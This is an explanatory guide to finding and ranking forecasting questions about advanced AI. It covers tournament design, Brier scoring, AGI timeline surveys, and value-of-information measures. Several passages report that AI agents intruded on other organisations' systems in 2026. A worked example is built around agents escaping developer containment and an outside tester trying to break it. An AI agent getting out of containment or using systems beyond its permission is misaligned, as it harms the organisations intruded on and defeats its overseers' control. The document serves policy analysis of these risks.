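# How to find and rank the questions about advanced AI that are worth forecasting

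## Why choosing the question is a separate task from forecasting it

Forecasting research studies how people and machines assign probabilities to future events. For advanced AI, the events might be a model passing a certain test, a government adopting a certain law, or an accident of a certain size. Most of the research examines who forecasts accurately, how to train forecasters, and how to combine their predictions. Choosing the questions is a separate task that comes first, and researchers know far less about how to do it well.

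A forecasting question is a question about a future event or quantity, worded so that people can later settle its answer. "Will AI replace programmers?" does not qualify, because two people could look at the same labour market in 2030 and disagree about the answer. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) comes much closer with the event of an AI system scoring above 70% by 2030 on APPS, a public set of programming problems. Even this needs resolution criteria, which are written rules for what counts as each answer, by what date and on whose evidence. For APPS, the rules would have to specify how many attempts the system gets at each problem and whose published score counts.

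Operationalization turns a vague concern into a question with rules for resolving it. This can depend on how a single word is defined. One question in a US intelligence tournament was about a "significant" outbreak of H5N1 bird flu in China in 2012. The organisers defined "significant" as at least 20 infected people and five casualties (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015, *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*).

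In a forecasting tournament, people or machines give probabilities on many such questions, and the organisers score them once the answers are known. Much of the evidence about good forecasting comes from the tournament with the bird flu question, which ran from 2011 to 2015. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored it. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, beat four other research groups. Each year the project moved the top 2% of its volunteers into elite teams and called them superforecasters (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014, *Forecasting Tournaments*). The word now means a generalist with a record of unusually accurate scored forecasts.

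### What a good score does and does not measure

IARPA compared the teams by their Brier scores. To compute one, take the gap between the probability a forecaster gave to each possible answer and what happened (1 for the answer that came true, 0 for the others), square each gap and add them up. Suppose a forecaster gives 75% to "yes" on a yes-or-no question, and the answer is yes:

(1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125

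Had the answer been no, the same forecast would have scored 1.125. Zero is perfect, 2 is the worst possible, and a permanent 50% earns 0.5. (Some writers halve all these numbers, so scores from different papers are not always comparable.)

Under this rule, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes 75% and reports it has an expected score of 0.375. Reporting either 100% or 50% instead would raise the expected score to 0.5, which is worse.

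The score does not depend on what the question was about. A forecaster who gives 75% to a baseball result and 75% to a nuclear test gets 0.125 for each if both happen. The raw score does not correct for difficulty either. Volunteers in the IARPA tournament could choose which questions to answer, so they could improve their averages by picking easy ones. Mellers and colleagues therefore standardised scores within each question before comparing people. They could do that because many forecasters answered every question and their results showed how hard it was, but those results do not show whether the answer would have been useful to anyone.

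### How the intelligence tournaments picked their questions

IARPA's *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) Program* (2010), a call for research teams to apply, sets out the original plan. At four points in the programme, each team would nominate 50 real-world problems and the references that would verify the answers. An IARPA manager would then assign every team the same problems, about 100 a year, and could choose whether to use the nominations. The problems were to cover political, military, economic, scientific and social events, on horizons from one month to somewhat over a year. Examples included whether a country would default on its debt in 2011 and how many cell phones would be in use worldwide by the end of that year. IARPA said it would judge the teams on how accurate their forecasts were and how well they communicated them.

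Forecasters received 199 questions in the first two years. The questions stayed open for between 2 and 418 days, with an average of 109. One asked whether North Korea would test a nuclear device between January 9 and April 1, 2012, and another asked whether Moody's, the rating agency, would downgrade Greek government debt within about two months. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that the total had passed 500 by the end of the fourth year.

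Accounts differ slightly on who wrote the questions. *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2015) says that IARPA and the project wrote them together to keep them relevant to intelligence analysis. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock recalled that the intelligence community wrote them at first and the project's political scientists took over in the third year. Either way, the organisers considered relevance, but they had no measure of it, and no team gained anything by proposing a better question.

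The organisers seem to have had a rule about difficulty. Kokotajlo (2019) writes in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* that they picked questions for which a reasonable answer would fall between 10% and 90%. His only source is a conversation with one superforecaster, so the exact limits are somewhat uncertain, but a rule of this kind makes sense for a contest. If an event does not happen, a forecaster who gave it 1% scores 0.0002, and one who gave it 3% scores 0.0018. Organisers would need a great many such questions to tell the better forecaster from the luckier one.

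The same rule is an odd filter for someone who wants to learn about the future, because it selects questions for how uncertain the answer is, regardless of what would follow from it. A coin toss passes, but an unlikely disaster fails, however bad it would be, and so does a near-certainty on which everybody's plans depend. Together with the short horizons, the rule also excludes most of what people worry about with advanced AI, where the outcomes are distant and many are improbable.

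### Rigor against relevance

By the time the tournament ended, Tetlock had seen that few forecasting questions are both rigorous and relevant. He calls a question rigorous if people can settle it within a set time and with no room for dispute, and relevant if it bears on the large debates that policymakers care about, such as whether the eurozone is stable or what Vladimir Putin intends. Forecasters can put a number on Spanish bond yields, but the yields on their own are weak evidence of whether the eurozone will survive. Tetlock compared researchers to the drunk who looks for his keys under the street lamp because the light is better there. They studied accuracy because they had a well-developed literature on measuring it and nothing comparable on the quality of questions.

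Tetlock's remedy was the question cluster, a set of small questions that together bear on a large one. To learn whether China was becoming more aggressive, one would ask about things such as clashes with Japan around disputed islands, fishing rights in the South China Sea, defence spending and drone sales. The political scientist Margaret Levi, who was in the audience, objected that such events might not add up to an answer, since each could have its own local cause. Tetlock conceded the point and claimed only that the answers should tip the debate one way or the other. In 2015 that claim was untested, because nobody had yet built clusters on a large scale.

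IARPA came to treat writing questions as a research problem. It says its later ForeST program, on science and technology, funded work on deriving questions from patterns in scientific papers and patents, and on having more than 10,000 scientists and engineers help develop and resolve questions.

### Why existential risk makes it harder

The conflict is greatest for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a collapse from which humanity could not recover. Karger and colleagues argue that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to this subject for two reasons.

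Feedback on long-range forecasts is slow. Forecasters improve by seeing their scores, and other people use those scores to learn whom to trust, but a question about 2070 won't produce a score in time to help either group. It is also unclear whether anyone can forecast that far ahead. In Tetlock's earlier research, which Kokotajlo quotes, the accuracy of expert predictions fell toward chance about five years out. The IARPA results mostly concerned geopolitics, so they didn't settle how predictable AI is. The superforecaster Kokotajlo interviewed guessed that it would be fairly easy to predict a continued fall in the price of computing hardware and very hard to predict the arrival of new technologies.

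Karger and colleagues think forecasters can be useful even if they can't see far ahead. They expect the most useful forecasters to be people who keep revising their views of the near future, so that policymakers can make small adjustments in time. But this makes the choice of questions more important. If forecasters can see only one to five years ahead, they can help with a question about 2070 only by forecasting nearer events that lead toward the outcome or away from it.

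Good proxies of that kind are hard to find, which is the other reason for the poor fit. In 2015, experts nominated three early signs of a scenario in which AI causes major disruption in white-collar work by about 2040. They looked for signs that would correlate strongly with the outcome and weakly with each other. Karger and colleagues find the result insightful but point out that the signs need to be more than plausible. They know of no objective way to check whether experts have picked the right signs from the vast number available, and the outcome that would test those choices is decades away.

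The paper proposes a portfolio of questions, some easy to settle but only loosely relevant, and others plainly relevant but hard to settle. For the hard ones, it suggests reciprocal scoring, in which two separate teams of proven forecasters each predict the other team's median answer and get their scores within days. Teams can do this with almost any judgment, including which questions are worth asking. The paper concedes that two teams can agree because they share a misconception. In the earlier experiments it cites, forecasters who predicted each other's answers were often as accurate as those who predicted events directly, at least in the short run. Those results are encouraging for short-run forecasts, but they don't show that such teams can pick good questions about 2070. The paper offers a research plan for that problem but no results.

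### Starting from the other end

Scenario planners and horizon scanners start with relevance and mostly do without scores. A scenario is a coherent account of one way the future could go, and planners usually write several, deliberately without attaching probabilities. Friedman and colleagues note that the US intelligence community leaves long-term predictions out of its *Global Trends* reports because it thinks they would be effectively meaningless. They also quote Thomas Fingar, a former chair of the National Intelligence Council, as saying that strategic analysis should identify the main streams of development, what drives them and which signs might show a change of course. Horizon scanning is a systematic search for early signs of developments that planners have not yet considered.

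| | What it produces | Usual horizon | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario planning | Several accounts of how the future could go | Often ten years or more | Planners make choices that hold up in more than one future |
| Horizon scanning | A list of early signs and neglected developments | Open, often several years | Planners hear of a development early enough to act |
| Tournament question-writing | Questions with resolution criteria | Weeks to about a year | Organisers can settle every answer, and the scores separate good forecasters from poor ones |

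Scenario planners can usually explain why a development matters, but they don't provide questions specific enough to score forecasts against. Combining scenario planning with forecasting requires a way to describe how a narrow, short-term question bears on a broad, long-term one.

The ultimate question is the long-run question that nearer questions are meant to inform, such as whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. A crux is a nearer question whose answer would change someone's estimate of the ultimate question. Cruxes can differ between people, because an answer that greatly changes one person's estimate may not change another's.

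Karger and colleagues illustrate the idea with two trees of conditional forecasts, which are probabilities that assume some other event does or does not happen. Both trees end in the catastrophe question, and both pass through the question of whether the world economy will be growing by more than 15% a year by 2045. The first tree starts with whether AI will pass 70% on the APPS benchmark by 2030. The chance of such growth is 45% if it does and 10% if it does not. The second starts with whether the Boston Red Sox will win the 2030 World Series, and the chance of such growth is 15% either way. A forecaster could get an excellent Brier score on the baseball question without adding to what anyone knows about AI.

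To compare possible starting points, they divide the gap between the average forecasts on the two branches by the typical disagreement among forecasters within a branch:

Evidence Ratio = |mean p(X given A) − mean p(X given not A)| ÷ average standard deviation within the branches

The full formula adds a small constant to the divisor. If forecasters' answers had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points on each branch, the APPS question would score 3.5 on the growth forecast and the baseball question would score zero.

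The ratio doesn't account for how likely A is. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly change anyone's estimate of nuclear extinction, but Karger and colleagues put its probability below 0.001%, so a question about it would almost certainly resolve "no" and forecasters would learn very little from it. Naval skirmishes in the South China Sea would change the estimate only slightly, but they are far more likely, at perhaps 1% to 10%. Karger and colleagues advise looking for questions between these extremes. Value of information, a later measure, does account for the probability of A. Even the skirmishes would fall at or below the 10% floor that Kokotajlo reports for the IARPA tournament.

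Finding cruxes about advanced AI involves several jobs, in roughly this order. The first is to settle the ultimate question and whose decisions the answer would serve. The second is to find a way to measure how informative a candidate question would be, since without one all plausible candidates look equally good. The candidates can come from scenarios, horizon scanning, expert interviews, disagreements between two camps, or language models. The questions that are kept need careful wording and a check before release, and because forecasters' time is limited, somebody has to choose a set that works together. Once some of the questions have resolved, researchers can use the scored forecasts to see which scenario is becoming more likely.

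## Deciding what the questions are meant to inform

A forecast about AI is useful to the extent that it could change what somebody does. Before looking for questions, it helps to write down who has to make a decision, by when, and between which options. The ultimate question should then be about the uncertain outcome that would make one option better than another.

### An example: outside audits of AI agents

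In an invented example, a government has until the end of 2027 to decide whether to require outside audits of how AI developers contain their agents or let developers check themselves. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, such as writing and running software. Containing them means keeping them out of computers and accounts they have no permission to use.

The worry behind the case has a factual basis. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that agents operated by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had intruded on other organisations' systems in the preceding months.

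The ultimate question is whether AI agents acting outside their developers' control will cause at least $10 billion of damage in total by the end of 2035. The government's advisers initially estimate a 10% chance. Unless the damage comes early, nobody will know the answer until after 2035, so a crux must resolve during 2027 to help with the decision itself. Cruxes that resolve later can still help the government decide whether to keep, tighten or repeal the rule.

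The 10% does not tell the government what to do. Suppose the audits would cost $200 million through 2035, and treat the damage, if it happens, as exactly $10 billion. On money alone, the audits are worth requiring if:

(probability without audits − probability with audits) × $10 billion > $200 million

The audits are therefore worth their cost only if they lower the probability by more than two percentage points. Suppose also that the advisers think there is a 50% chance that the government will require audits. Their 10% forecast is then the average of two conditional forecasts, one without audits and one with them. If those are 12% and 8%, the audits prevent $400 million of expected damage, which is twice their cost. If they are 10.5% and 9.5%, the audits prevent only $100 million, which is half their cost. Both pairs average 10%, so the 10% forecast alone isn't enough to determine whether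 the audits are worth requiring.

The conditional forecasts can mislead because governments often pass safety rules after something has gone wrong. A forecaster who believes that audits help might still give a higher probability of harm in the world with audits, because that world has probably already had a bad accident. The difference between the two forecasts would then be a poor measure of the audits' effect. One remedy is to ask forecasters to suppose that the government decided by coin toss whether to require audits.

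### When a date helps and when it doesn't

Much public forecasting about AI is about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, which roughly means AI that can do most or all of the work people can do. If a panel of experts moved its estimate from 2047 to 2035, the government's advisers might raise their 10% somewhat, but the new date wouldn't help them predict whether an auditor would find a hole in a developer's containment or whether the developer would then fix it. Agents were also able to break into other organisations' systems in 2026, whether or not they counted as AGI.

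A date can matter a great deal when the options take different amounts of time to work. If it takes six years to train enough auditors and the advisers expect dangerous agents within three, the government should look for something faster. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the policy research organisation RAND, separates policies that depend on timelines from those worth having anyway. Waiting to see how AI affects jobs before helping workers adjust makes sense only if the change is slow. Government expertise in testing AI systems is useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050.

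### How much depends on the definition

Someone who does need a date has to say what the date is for. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in the fall of 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked 1,714 of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. They asked 774 when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, which they called full automation of labor, and that forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116.

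The 69-year gap is strange because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do all or nearly all occupations. Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption, so slow adoption shouldn't explain the gap, although Grace and colleagues think some respondents may have misread the question as being about adoption. They also point to differences in how the questions were set up. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and to think of a job that would be among the last to go. Considering particular jobs may have led them to give later dates. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Grace and colleagues do not know which explanation is right.

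The format mattered too, even with the definition held fixed. Some respondents gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away. Others gave the number of years until the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. For machines that can do every task, the first format put the 50% point 34 years away and the second put it 17 years away. (Sarma and colleagues put such framing effects at ten to 15 years, which is too low for this case.)

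Definitions also change as people pass them on. Sarma and colleagues write that full automation of labor requires economic deployment, which is the opposite of what the survey told respondents. Elsewhere they say the 2047 question is about machines that can do most human professions as well as a typical person, a much lower standard that comes from an older survey. An official who relied on their account would misunderstand both dates.

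The 2023 survey is also getting old, and its results were moving fast even then: a year earlier the same two questions had produced 2060 and 2164. For newer figures there is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), on a survey from April and May 2026. Its organisers defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

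- In every primarily non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

They asked how likely it was that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. The median expert said 80%, as did superforecasters. Assuming it happens, the median estimate of the year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

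The experts' median of 2050 isn't comparable with the earlier survey's 2047, because it leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never reaches agreement this century. With that chance included, the probability of AGI by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. The overall median then falls somewhere between 2050 and 2065, the year by which experts gave a 75% chance if it happens at all. These figures are approximate, because medians from two separate answers need not combine exactly. The definitions also differ, since the newer one leaves out physical work, which should make AGI easier to reach.

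Other groups have chosen targets that lead to much earlier dates. According to Sarma and colleagues, the median forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting website, was about 2033 in early 2026. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises the Metaculus definition as too strict in some ways and too loose in others. The definition includes robotics, so an AI that could do any remote job might not meet it. But it has no test of long projects or new scientific ideas, so an AI could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

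In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast the arrival of something narrower, a "superhuman AI researcher". This means, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather keep its automated researchers and fire all its human ones than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. The forecasters all expect it in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development substantially. If an official is deciding whether to slow development that much, the forecast covers only the case where they decide not to.

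| Target | Who gave the forecast, and when | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | AI researchers, fall 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | 2047 |
| Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | AI researchers, fall 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | 2116 |
| Most panelists agree that AI outperforms strong professionals at non-physical work | Experts, spring 2026 (Longitudinal Expert AI Panel) | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
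| The Metaculus definition of AGI | Metaculus users, early 2026 (Sarma and colleagues) | About 2033 |
| A company would choose AI researchers over the best human ones | Six forecasters, November 2026 (Lifland and colleagues) | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |

Recent experience suggests that the survey dates are somewhat late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The 2026 panel's experts predicted the length of software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. Their median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR had already measured a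 model at 3.1 hours, close to the year-end forecast.

### Planning without an agreed date

Sarma and colleagues count eight definitions of AGI in use, from doing most economically valuable work to changing society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. They also separate three stages that people often conflate: a capability exists somewhere, businesses use it widely, and society changes measurably. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Which stage to forecast depends on the decision. Retraining programmes can respond to changes in jobs and wages, but security rules have to respond to the capability. The audit decision also has to respond to the capability, since an agent could escape from a developer's computers long before the public has access to it.

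They mainly advise people to stop treating forecasts as dates to plan around and to use them to structure scenarios instead. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. Officials could likewise identify AI futures that are plausible, would matter a lot and would catch them unprepared, and work out responses to each. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) also recommends that intelligence analysts use forecasting alongside scenario planning rather than in place of it.

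This works well for planning, which is fairly cheap. It works less well for expensive rules, because there are many plausible disasters and a government can't act against all of them. Sarma and colleagues concede that people can defend almost any amount of precautionary spending by pointing to catastrophic risks. A government still needs at least rough probabilities to choose between expensive options.

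Their advice on conditional questions is more useful for the audit decision. They point out that an official who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a given policy would change that chance, and they recommend asking how forecasts would differ under different policies. In the audit example, the pair of forecasts behind the 10% provides that comparison.

They also want governments to name in advance the developments that would make them revisit their plans, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own or substantially automating more than half of AI research. But they advise against tying automatic responses to such thresholds. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and mastered benchmarks meant to last for years, and none of these milestones alone led to a dramatic change in policy.

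### Whether officials use forecasts at all

Policymakers' record of using forecasts is discouraging so far. *Forecasting in Policymaking* (Spokojny, 2022) describes a study that found policymakers had essentially ignored the forecasts from the US intelligence tournament and a similar effort. Spokojny knew of nobody using forecasting methods anywhere in the US foreign policy process. *An assessment of methods to improve individual and institutional decision-making* (Paal) reports that US intelligence has not adopted the tournament's methods for its own decisions.

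Money is probably not the main obstacle. Paal cites a three-year tournament run by Norway's defence research establishment, with 240 questions and 1,375 participants, that required less than half of one researcher's annual work. Most of that work went into producing the questions.

Nobody seems to have tested the competing explanations for the neglect. Sarma and colleagues partly blame forecasts that don't show how a decision would affect the outcome. Paal stresses the time it takes to learn and apply the methods, and the conflict between rigor and relevance that Tetlock described. Spokojny thinks policymakers pick the forecasts that suit them and resist outsiders who work on their issues. If he is right, better questions alone won't be enough, and officials will have to help choose them.

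Spokojny proposes several ways to bring forecasts closer to decisions. Governments could just make them available, which he expects to achieve little, or build them into early warning systems for dangers such as mass atrocities. They could also ask forecasters how likely each policy option is to succeed, compared with doing nothing. This would force officials to state goals that they could later be seen to have missed, and he warns that it would draw forecasters into political fights. Such conditional forecasts fit the audit decision best, but he notes that researchers have not rigorously studied how well they work.

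His most ambitious proposal is to break a policy into the steps its success depends on and ask a forecasting question about each. For the audits, the questions would be whether developers will give auditors enough access, how many serious flaws the auditors will find in the first year, and what share of those flaws the developers will fix within six months. An official who expects the audits to work can then see which step other people doubt.

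### Lists of open questions

Writers on AI strategy have mostly chosen their questions differently, by thinking hard and writing a list. The philosopher Nick Bostrom looks for "crucial considerations", ideas or arguments that would change the whole direction of one's efforts and not just the details. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he argues that faster computer hardware, despite its apparent benefits, could bring forward very powerful AI and leave less time to learn to control it. Someone who accepts that argument might come to oppose work they had supported.

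In a 2017 essay on careers in AI policy, Carrick Flynn, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that the field was short of "disentanglement research", which sorts out a subject when people have not yet agreed on its basic concepts, questions or methods. He thought that until somebody does this, the field can't make good use of many other researchers, because it has no well-defined problems to give them.

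In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, who then helped lead the funder Open Philanthropy, published a list of important and actionable research questions. It covers how hard it will be to make advanced AI do what people intend, what the first hugely significant uses of AI will be, and what kind of research result would deserve a billion-dollar prize.

Unlike tournaments, lists like these start from what would change a major decision, and they can include a question before anyone knows how to measure the answer. But they depend on one person's judgment of what matters and don't estimate how much difference each answer would make.

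Most of the items are also not forecasting questions. Asking which result deserves a prize is asking for an idea, and no event will show that the answer was correct. Another item on Karnofsky's list, how to weigh different long-run futures against each other, is a question about values. How hard it is to control AI is at least partly a factual question, but people would first have to resolve the kind of confusion Flynn had in mind by agreeing on what counts as success.

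Sometimes a narrower question can stand in for part of an item. For example, nobody can score a forecast of how hard it is to control AI, so forecasters could instead predict whether, by the end of September 2027, a named outside tester will get an agent past the containment of at least three of the five largest developers. The audit decision could depend on the answer, which would be known in time.

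## Measuring how much an answer would tell

The government's advisers in the audit example put the chance of $10 billion of damage from uncontrolled AI agents at 10%. Suppose they have time to follow only one nearer question and are choosing between two:

- **The containment crux:** will the outside tester get past the containment of at least three of the five largest developers by the end of September 2027?
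- **The $5 billion crux:** will a single incident with an uncontrolled agent cause at least $5 billion of damage by the same date?

A "yes" on the $5 billion crux would raise their forecast from 10% to 90%, while a "yes" on the containment crux would raise it only to 30%. But they give the $5 billion incident only a 1% chance of happening and the tester a 20% chance of succeeding. Value of information (VOI) combines how far each answer would move a forecast with how likely that answer is.

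### From uncertainty to value of information

VOI is built on entropy, Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty. If someone gives an outcome a probability of x and it happens, their surprise is log₂(1/x) bits. An outcome they thought had a 50% chance carries 1 bit of surprise, one at 10% carries 3.32 bits, and one at 90% carries 0.15 bits. The entropy of a yes-or-no event is the surprise they should expect on average:

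H(x) = −x·log₂(x) − (1 − x)·log₂(1 − x)

Entropy peaks at 1 bit when x is 50% and falls to zero when x is 0% or 100%. At the advisers' 10% it is 0.469 bits.

VOI is the amount by which the answer to a crux should reduce that entropy on average:

VOI = H(p) − q·H(p₁) − (1 − q)·H(p₀)

- p is the current probability of "yes" on the ultimate question.
- q is the probability of "yes" on the crux.
- p₁ is the probability of "yes" on the ultimate question if the crux resolves "yes".
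- p₀ is the same probability if the crux resolves "no".

The four numbers have to fit together. Today's forecast must equal the average of the two forecasts the person expects to hold later, weighted by their chances:

p = q·p₁ + (1 − q)·p₀

This is the coherence condition. For the containment crux, a "no" would lower the advisers' forecast to 5%, and 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% is indeed 10%. For the $5 billion crux, the condition forces p₀ to be about 9.2%. The values are then:

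Containment crux: 0.469 − 0.2 × 0.881 − 0.8 × 0.286 = 0.064 bits

$5 billion crux: 0.469 − 0.01 × 0.469 − 0.99 × 0.443 = 0.026 bits

The containment crux is worth about two and a half times as much, although a "yes" would raise the forecast far less. Of the 10 percentage points of risk in the current forecast, six come from futures in which the tester succeeds (20% × 30%), and only 0.9 come from futures with a $5 billion incident by September 2027 (1% × 90%). The advisers will almost certainly learn that no such incident has happened, which will leave most of the risk in place.

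An unlikely event can still make a good crux if it accounts for much of the risk. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used VOI to rate questions that bear on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. One forecaster put the chance of extinction at 0.1%. The same forecaster gave a 0.5% chance that, by 2030, AI systems would be cutting large numbers of people off from things such as their money or the vote, and said that this would raise the extinction risk to 10%. That event therefore accounted for half of the forecaster's estimate of extinction risk, and the question about it got a very high score.

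### Percent of maximum

Bits are hard to interpret on their own, and they make it difficult to compare people. The most informative thing anyone could learn is the answer to the ultimate question itself, which would remove all of H(p). Dividing by that gives percent of maximum VOI:

Percent of maximum VOI = 100 × VOI ÷ H(p)

The containment crux scores 14% and the $5 billion crux 5.5%. The forecaster who put extinction at 0.1% started with only 0.011 bits of uncertainty, so no question could have been worth more than that to them. Their question scored 25% of that maximum.

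McCaslin and colleagues adopted the percentage so that people with very low estimates would not automatically get low scores, but it only partly succeeds. For example, an adviser might start at 0.1% and react to the containment crux in the same proportions as the others, tripling the estimate after a "yes" and halving it after a "no". Their VOI would be about 115 times lower in bits. In percentage terms the gap would be much smaller, at 4.8% against 14%.

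The code in *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* labels its output as bits but uses logarithms to base 10 instead of base 2, so it would give 0.019 for the containment crux. The percentage is the same in any base, as long as the numerator and denominator use the same one.

### One answer at a time

VOI is an average over both answers, and it can be tempting to ask how much each answer contributes. There are two ways to calculate that. One is the drop in entropy, H(p) − H(p′), where p′ is the forecast after the answer. The other is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new forecast is from the old one:

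KL = p′·log₂(p′/p) + (1 − p′)·log₂((1 − p′)/(1 − p))

For the containment crux they give:

| Answer | Chance | New forecast | Drop in entropy (bits) | KL divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 20% | 30% | −0.412 | 0.222 |
| No | 80% | 5% | 0.183 | 0.024 |
| Weighted average | | 10% | 0.064 | 0.064 |

The two measures have the same average, but in the "yes" row they have opposite signs. A successful break-in would leave the advisers less certain, because 30% is closer to 50% than 10% is, but they would still have learned a lot. In *CruxBench*, Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone whose confidence in a candidate falls from 90% to 50% after a scandal, where the drop in entropy is −0.531 bits and the divergence is 0.737 bits. They also prove that the two measures have the same average whenever the forecasts are coherent.

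In a footnote, McCaslin and colleagues mistakenly equate the divergence after a "yes" with the drop in entropy after a "yes". This doesn't affect their scores, because they average over both answers.

This also means that nobody can work out a crux's VOI afterwards from what happened. If the tester fails, the advisers' forecast will move by only 0.024 bits, but that would be no evidence that they had overrated the question. Dai and colleagues therefore average over many cruxes when they use market prices to measure how informative language models' questions are.

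### Other ways to rank questions

A likelihood ratio is the probability of an answer if the ultimate outcome will happen, divided by its probability if the outcome won't. The answer multiplies the odds of the outcome by this ratio. Absolute change, which is simpler, is the average number of percentage points by which the answer should move the forecast. A third alternative works like VOI but uses the expected Brier score on the ultimate question instead of entropy.

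| Measure | Containment crux | $5 billion crux |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of a "yes" | 3.9 | 81 |
| Expected absolute change | 8 points | 1.6 points |
| Expected improvement in Brier score | 0.020 | 0.013 |
| VOI | 0.064 bits | 0.026 bits |

Only the likelihood ratio favours the $5 billion crux, because it ignores how unlikely the "yes" is. Averaging the ratio over both answers, as some psychologists have done, reverses the order here but doesn't solve the problem. Nelson (2005), in *Finding useful questions*, recorded the sex and a few visible features of about 500 people walking across a university campus. None of the men wore a skirt and none of the women had a beard, so a "yes" on either feature would have revealed a passer-by's sex with certainty, and the average likelihood ratio was infinite for both. But few people had either feature, so someone who asked about a skirt would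 guess correctly only 52% of the time, and someone who asked about a beard 59%, compared with 93% for hair length.

The case against absolute change is weaker, and its ranking sometimes differs from VOI's but is still defensible. Nelson's example is an invented planet where 70% of the creatures are gloms and the rest are fizos. All gloms wear a hula hoop, and so do 62% of fizos. Among gloms, 28% drink iced tea, compared with 78% of fizos. Asking whether a creature wears a hoop has an 11% chance of proving that it is a fizo, and otherwise raises the probability that it is a glom only from 70% to 79%. Asking about tea never proves anything, but it moves that probability to either 45% or 88%. The expected absolute change is 21 points for tea and 16 for the hoop. VOI reverses the order, with 0.160 bits for tea and 0.221 for the hoop, because it gives more weight to changes that bring the probability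 close to certainty.

That extra credit seems right for improbable disasters. A fall from 1% to 0.1% and a fall from 50% to 49.1% are both changes of 0.9 percentage points, but the first removes nine-tenths of the risk and the second only about 2% of it. The divergence is about 40 times larger for the first.

The choice of measure matters more as the list of candidate questions gets longer. When Nelson generated random sets of questions, the main measures produced different rankings for 7% of sets of two questions, most sets of six, and more than 99% of sets of 15.

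### When two people disagree

A question can be informative for two people without reducing their disagreement. Value of discrimination (VOD) is how much they should expect the answer to reduce it. McCaslin and colleagues measure disagreement by how much expected accuracy each person would gain by adopting the other's forecast if the other were right. This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence in each direction, and the figures below add the two.

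Suppose one adviser, Ana, puts the $10 billion outcome at 20%, and another, Ben, puts it at 2%. Their disagreement is 0.65 bits. They give these forecasts for the containment crux:

| | Chance of "yes" on the crux | Forecast after "yes" | Forecast after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60% | 30% | 5% |
| Ben | 5% | 21% | 1% |

Ana and Ben largely agree about what a break-in would mean but disagree about whether it will happen. Either answer would reduce their disagreement, to 0.06 bits after a "yes" and 0.10 bits after a "no". Averaging those figures requires a single probability for the crux, so McCaslin and colleagues use the geometric mean of the two people's odds, which gives 22% here. The expected disagreement is then 0.09 bits, so VOD is 0.56 bits, or 86% of their current disagreement.

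VOD is negative when people expect the answer to increase their disagreement. Suppose Ana and Ben both see a 50% chance that developers will report no containment failures to the government in 2027. Ben would take a clean record as a sign of safety and go down to 1%, while Ana would suspect concealment and go up to 30%. If developers do report failures, Ben would go up to 3% and Ana down to 10%. The expected disagreement is 0.85 bits, and VOD is −0.20.

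This doesn't require opposite reactions. If two coherent forecasters give a crux the same probability, its VOD can't be positive. The gap between them after the answer must average today's 18 points, as it does here with 29 points after one answer and 7 after the other, and widening the gap lowers VOD more than narrowing it by the same amount raises it. Two people who want events to settle their argument should therefore look for a crux to which they give different probabilities.

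### Informing a belief and informing a decision

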